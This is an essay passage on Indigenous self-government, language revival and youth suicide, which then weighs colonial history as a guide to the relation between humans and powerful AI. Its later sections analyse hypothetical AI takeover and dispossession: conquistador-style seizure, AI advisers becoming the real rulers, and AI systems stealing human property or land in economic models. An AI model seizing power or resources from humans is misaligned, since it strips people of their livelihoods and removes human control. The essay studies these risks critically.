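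The number of speakers does not explain the pattern. Navajo has more than three times as many speakers as Greenlandic, but young Navajos are much less likely to learn their language than young Greenlanders are. A Greenlander can go to school, follow a debate in parliament and deal with most officials in Greenlandic. Newcomers have never outnumbered Inuit there, and since the 1840s a college in Nuuk has trained teachers who speak the language. But Danish remains important for well-paid jobs, and the dialects of the east and far north are in more danger than the standard language.

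Inuktut has official status much like Greenlandic's. Inuit control Nunavut's government, which the Nunavut Agreement helped to create, and in 2008 that government promised bilingual schooling in every grade by 2019. Self-government let Inuit choose the language of their schools, but Nunavut had far too few Inuit teachers, while Greenland already had a generation of trained teachers. In 2020 the government postponed bilingual schooling in the last grades until 2039. In 2021 Nunavut Tunngavik, which had sued Canada over Inuit employment, sued the territory over the delay.

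### Community control and youth suicide

*Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998), by the psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde, suggests that much more than language may depend on self-government. They studied suicides among people aged 15 to 24 in 196 First Nations communities in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. The rate was around 110 per 100,000 a year, about five times that of other young people in the province, but it varied enormously between communities.

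Chandler and Lalonde checked each community for six things: a degree of self-government, a history of pursuing land claims, facilities for cultural activities, and control over schools, over health services, and over police and fire services. Communities with none of the six had about 138 youth suicides per 100,000 a year. The rate was lower in communities that had more of them, and the few communities with all six had no youth suicides. Self-government showed the largest difference, with a rate of 18 in communities that had it and 121 in those that didn't.

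They found a similar pattern for 1993 to 2000. In a 2007 study with Darcy Hallett, they found a youth suicide rate of 13 per 100,000 in communities where at least half the members could hold a conversation in their own language, and 97 per 100,000 in the other communities.

Some of these results are weaker evidence than they look because the numbers are small. In a community with 80 young people, a rate of 110 suicides per 100,000 a year means about 0.5 suicides would be expected in six years, so there is roughly a 60% chance of none. A rate of zero in a handful of small communities therefore proves little. The steady fall across all the groups is better evidence, because chance would rarely produce it.

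Self-government may also be a result of community health instead of its cause, since a community in less distress may find it easier to take over a school or pursue a land claim. The word "cultural" is questionable too, because running a fire service reflects local control more than tradition.

Local control may help prevent suicide in British Columbia, but it evidently doesn't do so everywhere. The hardest case is Greenland, whose people have far more self-government than any First Nation in British Columbia and mostly speak their own language. Its suicide rate has still been around 80 per 100,000 for decades, one of the highest in the world. The rate rose steeply during the 1970s and stayed high after home rule began in 1979.

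### Bringing a language back

By the 1970s only about a fifth of Māori spoke Māori fluently, and most of those were middle-aged or older. In 1982 Māori communities opened the first *kōhanga reo*, or language nest, a preschool where older speakers look after children and speak only Māori. By 1993 there were about 800, with over 14,000 children. Parents also pressed for schools that would continue teaching in Māori. The Waitangi Tribunal supported them in 1986 by finding that the Treaty protected the language, and Parliament made Māori an official language the next year.

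The results are good but mixed. Between 2001 and 2013, the number of Māori who could hold a conversation in the language fell from about 130,500 to about 125,400, and their share of the Māori population fell from 25% to 21%. The total number of speakers in New Zealand, including many who are not Māori, then rose from about 148,000 in 2013 to 214,000 in 2023. Fewer children attend language nests (Māori-immersion preschools) now than in 1993. The nests probably kept Māori from becoming a language spoken only by older people, without making it the everyday language of most families.

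From 1986, Navajo parents could choose a Navajo immersion class at a public school in Fort Defiance, Arizona. By fourth grade, the immersion pupils did about as well in English as pupils in the ordinary classes, and better in mathematics. The pupils in the ordinary classes knew less Navajo than they had in kindergarten. The parents who chose immersion may have been unusually committed, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the programme's benefits. Still, the results are evidence against the common fear that learning in Navajo harms children's English.

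Reviving a very small language requires teaching adults as well as children. Inari Sámi, spoken in northern Finland, had only a few hundred speakers and almost none under 20 when a language nest opened in 1997. The parents' generation had lost the language at school, so there was nobody to teach the older children. In 2009 a course took 17 adults out of their jobs for a year and paired them with elderly speakers, and several became teachers or journalists.

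Learning a language can also be painful. Pia Lane, a linguist who sat on Norway's truth commission, already spoke fluent English and French when she decided to learn Kven as an adult. In the University of Oslo's *To long for a language*, she recalls feeling vulnerable and not fully understanding her own reactions.

### Who decides what counts as continuity

Protection can damage a people if outsiders decide what to protect. In the early twentieth century, Swedish officials held that "a Lapp should remain a Lapp". From 1913 they put the children of reindeer herders in separate nomad schools, often in huts and with a deliberately limited education, so that the children would not get used to settled life. Officials gave Sámi who did not herd no such protection and expected them to become Swedes. The policy kept herders on mountain pasture that farmers could not use and stopped them from competing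 for land and jobs elsewhere. The Swedish truth commission counts the nomad schools among the state's wrongs.

Denmark also wanted Greenlanders to remain hunters, because its trading monopoly made money from seal blubber. But Greenland's schools taught in Greenlandic, which is partly why the language is strong today.

Courts can also freeze a culture in its past form. Dorothy Van der Peet, a Stó:lō woman in British Columbia, sold ten salmon in 1987 and was charged with breaking fishing rules. In *R. v. Van der Peet* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada held that section 35 protects only practices that were integral to a people's distinctive culture before contact with Europeans. The Stó:lō had fished for centuries, but the Court did not accept that selling fish had been central to their culture, so Van der Peet lost. Two judges dissented, and critics have objected ever since that no one would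 define other Canadians' rights by what their ancestors did before 1800.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that preserving a culture usually means preserving a favoured snapshot of it, although cultures live by borrowing and changing. The philosopher Will Kymlicka had already addressed this kind of worry in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), which distinguished a community's survival from its character at any one moment. He argued that a people can give up a religion or an occupation and remain the same people, as long as its own members make the change.

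Navajo history fits Kymlicka's view well. Sheep and wool weaving are now close to the centre of what Navajos regard as traditional life, although the Spanish brought the sheep. When federal officials killed hundreds of thousands of Navajo animals in the 1930s to stop overgrazing, Navajos rightly experienced it as an attack on their culture, because they had chosen to adopt sheep but the government forced this loss on them.

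This answer is weak because the members of a people often choose separately. In *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973), the anthropologist Pertti Pelto described how Skolt Sámi herders in Finland took up snowmobiles in the 1960s. Each herder had good reason to buy one, since those without could not keep up. But the machines were expensive, and within a few years many families had too few reindeer left to live on. Language loss works in much the same way. One family that speaks English at home gives its children an advantage and barely affects Navajo, but when most families do it, the language disappears, even if nearly all of them wanted it to survive. A government that can fund schools in the language gives families a way to act together.

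A community's choice can also exclude some of its own people. Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico admitted the children of men who married outsiders but not the children of women who did. Julia Martinez had married a Navajo, and her children grew up in the pueblo and spoke its language, Tewa, but could not become members. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not overrule the pueblo on this. In 2012 the pueblo's members voted in favour of changing the rule.

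## Whether the historical record applies to humans and AI

Every people described so far dealt with other humans, and some judges, missionaries and voters among them took its side. An AI system might share none of their scruples, or it might share most of them because humans trained it. Writers on AI still draw opposite lessons from colonial history. Some think it shows that a stronger newcomer seizes whatever it wants, and others that the newcomer usually has reasons not to.

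### The conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three conquests that an AI takeover would need a smaller advantage than people assume. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he held the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513 Afonso de Albuquerque had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand men, against enemies who also had cannons.

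Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, concludes that a small force with a modest lead in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a huge society, even while its members fight each other. So an AI system might not need vastly superior weapons to do the same. He suggests imagining a war between humans in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

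Readers objected that smallpox accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He stood by the argument again in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. The Portuguese case supports him, since it involved no plague. The Mexican case is harder to interpret, because smallpox reached the Aztec capital months before the final siege.

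These conquests are only indirect evidence about promises, but the fate of Cortés's allies is more relevant. In the final assault he had about a thousand Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that resented Aztec power. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Tlaxcala still did better than most. It kept its own council and some of its land under Spanish rule for three centuries, though it paid tribute and epidemics killed most of its people.

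### Would AI systems worry about setting a precedent?

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, cites past conquests to show that conquerors seldom take everything. Some Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and some Indian princely houses kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi proposes letting advanced AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they would depend on the same law that protects human owners. He works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.

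His main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the proceeds. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. AI systems would face the same worry even after human labour had become worthless. Each generation could expect a better one to replace it, so none would want a rule that let stronger systems take the property of obsolete ones.

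In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan doubts that the worry would spread so easily. He suggests that AI systems could agree to rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi replies that every system expects to become unproductive one day.

The indigenous record supports Filan here. The United States took Indian land for a century while white Americans went on buying, selling and improving their own. *Johnson v. M'Intosh* had put Indian title in a separate legal category, so settlers had no reason to see its loss as a threat to their own deeds. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed a Tlingit clan nothing for selling timber from land the clan claimed. Other Alaskans don't seem to have seen the ruling as a threat to their own homes.

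Assadi could answer that these peoples stood outside the American property system, whereas humans and AI systems would share one from the start. That is true of many of these peoples, but the Osage held their headrights under an act of Congress, and county courts still put them under guardians who robbed them.

The conquerors who left people their land also wanted those people's work or taxes. Assadi recalls a Mongol plan to kill the Chinese and turn their farms into pasture. An adviser stopped it by pointing out that living farmers pay taxes. Spain likewise ruled Mexico, and Britain India, through people whose work they wanted. Settlers in North America mostly wanted the land, and Indigenous losses there came much closer to total.

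Assadi argues that even Cherokee removal was irrational for the United States, because Jefferson's policy would have obtained most of the land by trade and breaking the treaties made other nations harder to bargain with. His argument has some merit, since the Second Seminole War, which began over removal from Florida, cost the government at least $30 million, and about 1,500 servicemen died in it. But the Cherokee council had already refused to sell more land, so Jefferson's policy had reached its limit, and other nations kept signing treaties after 1838 because even a bad bargain was better for them than war.

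Removal could also have been a net loss for the country while greatly benefiting the Georgians who won Cherokee farms in a lottery, because federal taxpayers funded the army. *Raid or Trade?* attributes many of the later wars to the same division of costs. Even if AI systems as a group would lose by robbing humans, that would protect humans only if the systems able to rob them would bear the loss.

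Filan's other objection is that property rights are hard to restore after a first breach. He imagines that each AI system has a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property. With 100 systems acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 39%, and with 500 it is about 92%. Once one system has seized property, the others have less reason to hold back. Events in the 1830s fit this fairly well, since Alabama and Mississippi extended their laws over tribal land at about the same time as Georgia, and the federal government let all three do it.

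Assadi replies that AI systems might police each other, as the United States should have policed settlers on Cherokee land. Filan points out that nobody could easily police President Jackson. In the Black Hills, the Army did turn prospectors back for a while, until Grant decided it should stop. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at perhaps 5 to 10% if AI systems have property rights, and about twice that if they don't. He accepts that property rights would help little against a single system that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy.

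### What happened in Tasmania

Assadi names Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything made sense for the conqueror. In his account, the Tasmanians had lost most of their technology during some 10,000 years of isolation and had no authorities who could negotiate. They lost a brief war, and the survivors died out in exile for reasons nobody fully understands. In the interview, he calls them "pretty much extinct" but acknowledges one small population of mixed descent.

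Historians give a quite different account. Clements's *Historic Battles and Exile in Tasmania*, an extract from a book he wrote with Henry Reynolds, describes eight years of fighting in which Tongerlongeter, leader of the Oyster Bay nation, and his ally Montpelliatta terrified the colony. Aboriginal fighters killed some 258 colonists. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a line to drive them out, but the line captured only two people.

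Arthur then turned to diplomacy through his envoy, George Augustus Robinson, who reached an armistice with the two chiefs at the end of 1831. Arthur received the chiefs at Government House in Hobart on 7 January 1832. So there were authorities with whom the governor could negotiate. Deakin University Library's catalogue entry for another history of the conflict also mentions diplomacy and attempts to share land.

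Ten days after the meeting, the chiefs and their people sailed for Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. Nobody recorded the talks, but Clements finds it inconceivable that they agreed to permanent exile. According to the Aboriginal Land Council of Tasmania's *Wybalenna*, the colony promised them a season away, with everything they needed, before they returned home.

Walter Arthur and seven other exiled men (1846) wrote in their *Petition to Her Majesty Queen Victoria* that they "were not taken Prisoners but freely gave up our Country" after defending themselves. They recalled an agreement with Robinson and the governor, and added that "we have made our part of it good". Their account is one side's memory, fourteen years later, of a promise that neither side seems to have written down. Still, it fits the armistice and the meeting in Hobart much better than the idea that nobody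 could negotiate.

The causes of death on Flinders Island are also fairly clear. The National Museum of Australia's *Residence of the Aborigines, Flinders Island, by John Skinner Prout, 1846* reports that the authorities exiled 134 people to the island's Wybalenna settlement in the early 1830s. Many died amid disease, poor housing and neglect, and 47 people were left in 1847. The Land Council estimates that 300 people lived in exile there over the whole period. TheCollector's *The “Friendly” Aboriginal Missions in Tasmania That Became a Death Trap* reports 29 deaths in 1837 and eight more in an influenza outbreak in 1839.

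According to the Land Council, Tasmanian Aboriginal people today descend from around nine women who survived the war and the exile. Some of these women had lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census, though not all of them have Tasmanian ancestors. The community now holds the land at Wybalenna, but less than 1% of Tasmania is back in Aboriginal ownership. The community has also rebuilt a language, palawa kani, from written records of the original Tasmanian languages.

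The Tasmanian colony struck a bargain with Aboriginal Tasmanians and broke it as soon as they had given up their means of fighting, which is a plain example of the commitment problem. This weakens Assadi's argument that Tasmania, as an extreme case in which bargaining was impossible, has little bearing on AI systems that can talk to humans. His other point, that the two societies had never shared a system of property, still holds.

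### Objections to the parable

The mistake about Tasmania also shows what can go wrong when people use indigenous history as a parable. The parable depends on a people having vanished, and colonists had long wrongly called Truganini, who died in 1876, the last Tasmanian. Her people have spent generations correcting this. Nunami Sculthorpe-Green has written an installation for the chapel at Wybalenna that the Land Council presents as "our story, our way".

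The comparison is also awkward because many people who fear dispossession by AI live on land that their own governments took from Indigenous peoples, and some of them are very rich. They use Indigenous peoples' losses to describe one they have not suffered, while many of the original claims are still unsettled. The comparison can also repeat the colonists' habit of ranking peoples by how advanced they were. Assadi, for example, likens the Tasmanians to humans of half a million years ago. But the Cherokee lost their land even though they had a constitution and a newspaper.

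These are good reasons to check the facts against Indigenous peoples' own accounts, and to study how the states that made the promises behaved rather than the supposed backwardness of the peoples who received them. The comparison still has some value because a state's reasons for breaking its word may well apply to other powerful agents.

Indigenous peoples would also have to live in any protected human domain. If governments turned most of the Earth into preserves, as in *AI 2040*, much of that land would belong to indigenous peoples or be claimed by them. Some of the governments drawing the boundaries would be the same ones that broke earlier promises to them.

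### Would abundance or usefulness protect humans?

Assadi's proposal relies on AI systems wanting to protect each other's property. A simpler hope is that they would leave the Earth alone because space is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at roughly $170 billion, is $77. Arnault could easily spare that much, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks.

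Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could pay for their sunlight by working. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, a result known as comparative advantage. But this result assumes that the workers will go on existing. Suppose the land that feeds one worker would yield 10 units a year if a machine used it, and the worker produces 3. An owner who cares only about output does better without the worker. Yudkowsky's own examples are horses after the arrival of cars, and Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

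Juukan Gorge supports this argument, because Rio Tinto destroyed an irreplaceable site there for a very small gain. But if an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth, even a slight wish to spare it would be enough. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that Arnault's willingness to spend the $77 matters far more than his wealth. In Rondônia, a few officials kept ranchers out of one man's forest because they were concerned for him.

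The blogger Beren is more hopeful for this reason. Beren roughly estimates that rich societies spend 30% of their income on welfare and 0.1% on foreign aid, while a billionth of the stars within reach would support trillions of humans. Beren also argues that existing property rights would be an obvious thing for many AI systems to agree on. However, a single dominant AI would have no such reason to leave humans anything unless it was aligned with them, and fierce competition between AI systems could slowly squeeze humans out, Beren adds.

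*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states treat people well because they need them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, repeated that argument to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He thinks humans might live comfortably for a long time after AI takes over the work, while the machine economy still has room to grow. He expects the danger to come later, when land or energy runs short again. By then, an acre that keeps one family alive might support millions of virtual minds, and the rest of society could come to see the family as "criminally decadent". Duvenaud admits he has no conclusive argument that humans couldn't keep a small rent forever.

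The timing Duvenaud describes resembles that of the loss of the Sioux grassland, which settlers left alone until little other land remained. His claim about need fits the record less well. The United States had no more need of Native labour in 1975, when it passed the Self-Determination Act, than in 1887, when it passed the Dawes Act. Denmark has widened Greenland's autonomy even though it loses money on the territory. Much of the change was in what voters and judges would accept. Duvenaud could reply that their opinions counted only because the state needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. History cannot settle this, because every state so far has needed its majority population.

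### Thompson's model of trade and theft

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2026), gives the most precise argument that disaster is avoidable. Thompson assumes a superintelligence that cares nothing for humans but wants something they produce, such as zinc, which it can buy or steal. He then removes humanity's protections from the model one at a time.

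In the first version, humans can still punish the AI for theft. Suppose they lose 50 from a theft and would lose 20 by punishing it. They will punish it, and because the AI can foresee this, it trades instead. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, they put up with the theft. In the next version, no human government can punish the AI, but people can move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The local AI then has a reason to take only part of what they make.

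In the third version humans have nowhere to go. The AI can steal everything at once, after which people have little reason to produce more, or it can tax them every year. It prefers to tax if:

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the AI gains in the first year by taking everything, s is what it can still take in each later year, and T is the yearly tax. δ (delta), the value today of one unit received next year, measures the AI's patience. Thompson gives no numbers, but with illustrative values of S = 100, s = 5 and T = 40, the AI will tax rather than take everything if δ is at least 60/95, or about 0.63.

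| Patience (δ) | Total value of taxing | Total value of stealing | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 105 | Stealing |
| 0.63 | 108 | 109 | About equal |
| 0.9 | 400 | 145 | Taxing |

Finally, even when the AI gets only one chance to take anything, humans can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on until it pays in advance for more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose a credible sanction, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. Training AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers recommend for safety, could therefore make a powerful one more destructive.

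The condition about sanctions matches the cases well. South Tyrol had Austria's backing and Greenland had NATO's, while the Cherokee had a court that could not enforce its judgment. The model also explains why some guarantors did nothing. Britain and France lost little when Germany took Memel in 1939 and would have risked a war by resisting, so punishing the breach was a worse option for them than accepting it.

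The ability to leave matters much less in the historical cases than in the model. It restrains a ruler who wants people's labor, but the United States wanted tribes to leave. Sitting Bull took his followers to Canada in 1877, the year Congress seized the Black Hills, and most of them returned within about four years because of hunger. Greenland has a better way to leave, because it could become independent and keep its territory.

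A government that expects to last for centuries can be patient, but patience did not protect the Sioux either, because the gold in the Black Hills was worth far more to the United States than any tax on the Sioux could have been. Denmark was closer to Thompson's patient ruler while its trading monopoly profited from what Greenlanders hunted. Greenlanders had lost the protection those profits gave them by the time of the coil campaign, when they were costing Denmark money.

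Suppose, in the formula, that the AI can run the humans' land itself once they are gone, so that s rises from 5 to 60. With δ at 0.5, stealing is worth 160 and taxing 80. With δ at 0.9, stealing is worth 640 and taxing 400. Stealing is worth more than taxing at any level of patience, and the gap grows as the AI becomes more patient. So the worst outcome doesn't require a short-sighted AI if the AI values the space humans occupy more than what they make. Thompson rules this out by assuming that human output stays valuable to the AI, which is the claim about comparative advantage that Yudkowsky disputes.

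Refusing to produce is effective only for people who can feed themselves. The Cree could hold out for a good price from Quebec in 2002, but the Sioux could not in 1876 because they depended on government rations. People who live on a citizen's dividend from an AI economy would be in much the same position as the Sioux.

### How humans' position would differ

The table compares humanity's likely position with that of the peoples in the record. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

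| Difference | Effect on humans' prospects | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No kin-state | Worse than Åland or South Tyrol, similar to most indigenous peoples | High |
| No conscience or courts known to be shared | Worse, perhaps much worse | Low |
| Perhaps no labour or votes that AI needs | Worse | Moderate |
| Faster change | Worse | High if AI speeds up growth greatly |
| No outside refuge | Slightly worse | Moderate |
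| A small need for resources | Slightly better | Moderate |
| No imported epidemic | Better | Fairly high |
| No influx of settlers | Little or no better, because AI systems can multiply | Moderate |
| All legal authority at the start | Slightly better | Moderate |
| A chance to set terms in advance | Better if someone can enforce them | Moderate |
| Humans build and train the AI | Better, perhaps decisively | Low |

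Austria could advocate for South Tyrol, but humanity as a whole has no outside group of humans to advocate for it. One AI system might protect humans against another, but Memel and Tlaxcala are warnings that a protector with its own ambitions may take over the people it protects.

Whether AI systems would have a conscience could matter more than most of the other questions. Indigenous peoples recovered much of what they have through the majority's own judges and voters, often long after the damage. Even in 1830, nearly half the US House voted against the Indian Removal Act. AI systems that learn from human writing may pick up some of the same scruples, but nobody knows whether these would hold against a strong incentive to ignore them.

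Humans may also lose the bargaining power that comes from useful labour. Many indigenous peoples had little of this power to begin with, so the historical record already covers that situation. The comparison is weaker for voting. Māori use their reserved seats in Parliament, but human votes would be worth much less if elected governments no longer controlled the army or the economy.

Every safeguard would last for less time if AI sped up economic change. An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, so Åland's guarantee has lasted through four to five doublings. If AI made the economy double every year, a human domain would go through as much change in less than five years. The Sioux waited 57 years for their judgment, so courts would be far too slow. Having no refuge from AI matters less, because fleeing seldom saved a people's land, although it has helped isolated groups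 in the Amazon survive.

Needing a small share of resources would give humans only modest protection. Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts would run every living human body, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Indian land was also a small share, about 7% of the contiguous United States in 1887, and nearly two-thirds of it was gone by 1934.

The absence of epidemics is a more solid advantage. Disease weakened indigenous peoples, including those of Mexico and the Yanomami, before or while outsiders took their land. An AI system would not carry infections to which humans lack immunity, although somebody could still engineer one on purpose. The absence of settlers is less reassuring. British settlers took about eighteen years to outnumber Māori, but a company can copy an AI system as fast as it can supply the computers. Assadi expects AI systems to own most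 property eventually, whatever humans do. Åland's restrictions on who may vote and buy land are the closest historical precedent for a defence against this.

Humans start with all the legal authority, but this is a smaller advantage than it seems, because Māori chiefs also held authority over their land in 1840. Humans, however, have armies, courts and control over the data centres, so they start from a stronger position than any of these peoples. They could use that position to set terms while they are still strong, as the Osage did for minerals and Greenland did for mining revenue. Terms set in advance can still be ignored, as Congress ignored the three-quarters rule in the Fort Laramie treaty within nine years. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a social contract with AI systems in place of control by threats, and treats shared moral values as possible but not assured.

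No indigenous people could choose settlers' goals, but AI companies try to choose the goals of their systems. If they succeed and those goals last, AI systems, as the stronger side, might keep their promises without enforcement. Yudkowsky thinks companies cannot do this with present methods. Assadi expects it to be fairly easy for the first systems but expects the values of later ones to drift. Humans would then depend on their property rights when they had much less power to correct the AI systems meant to respect those rights.
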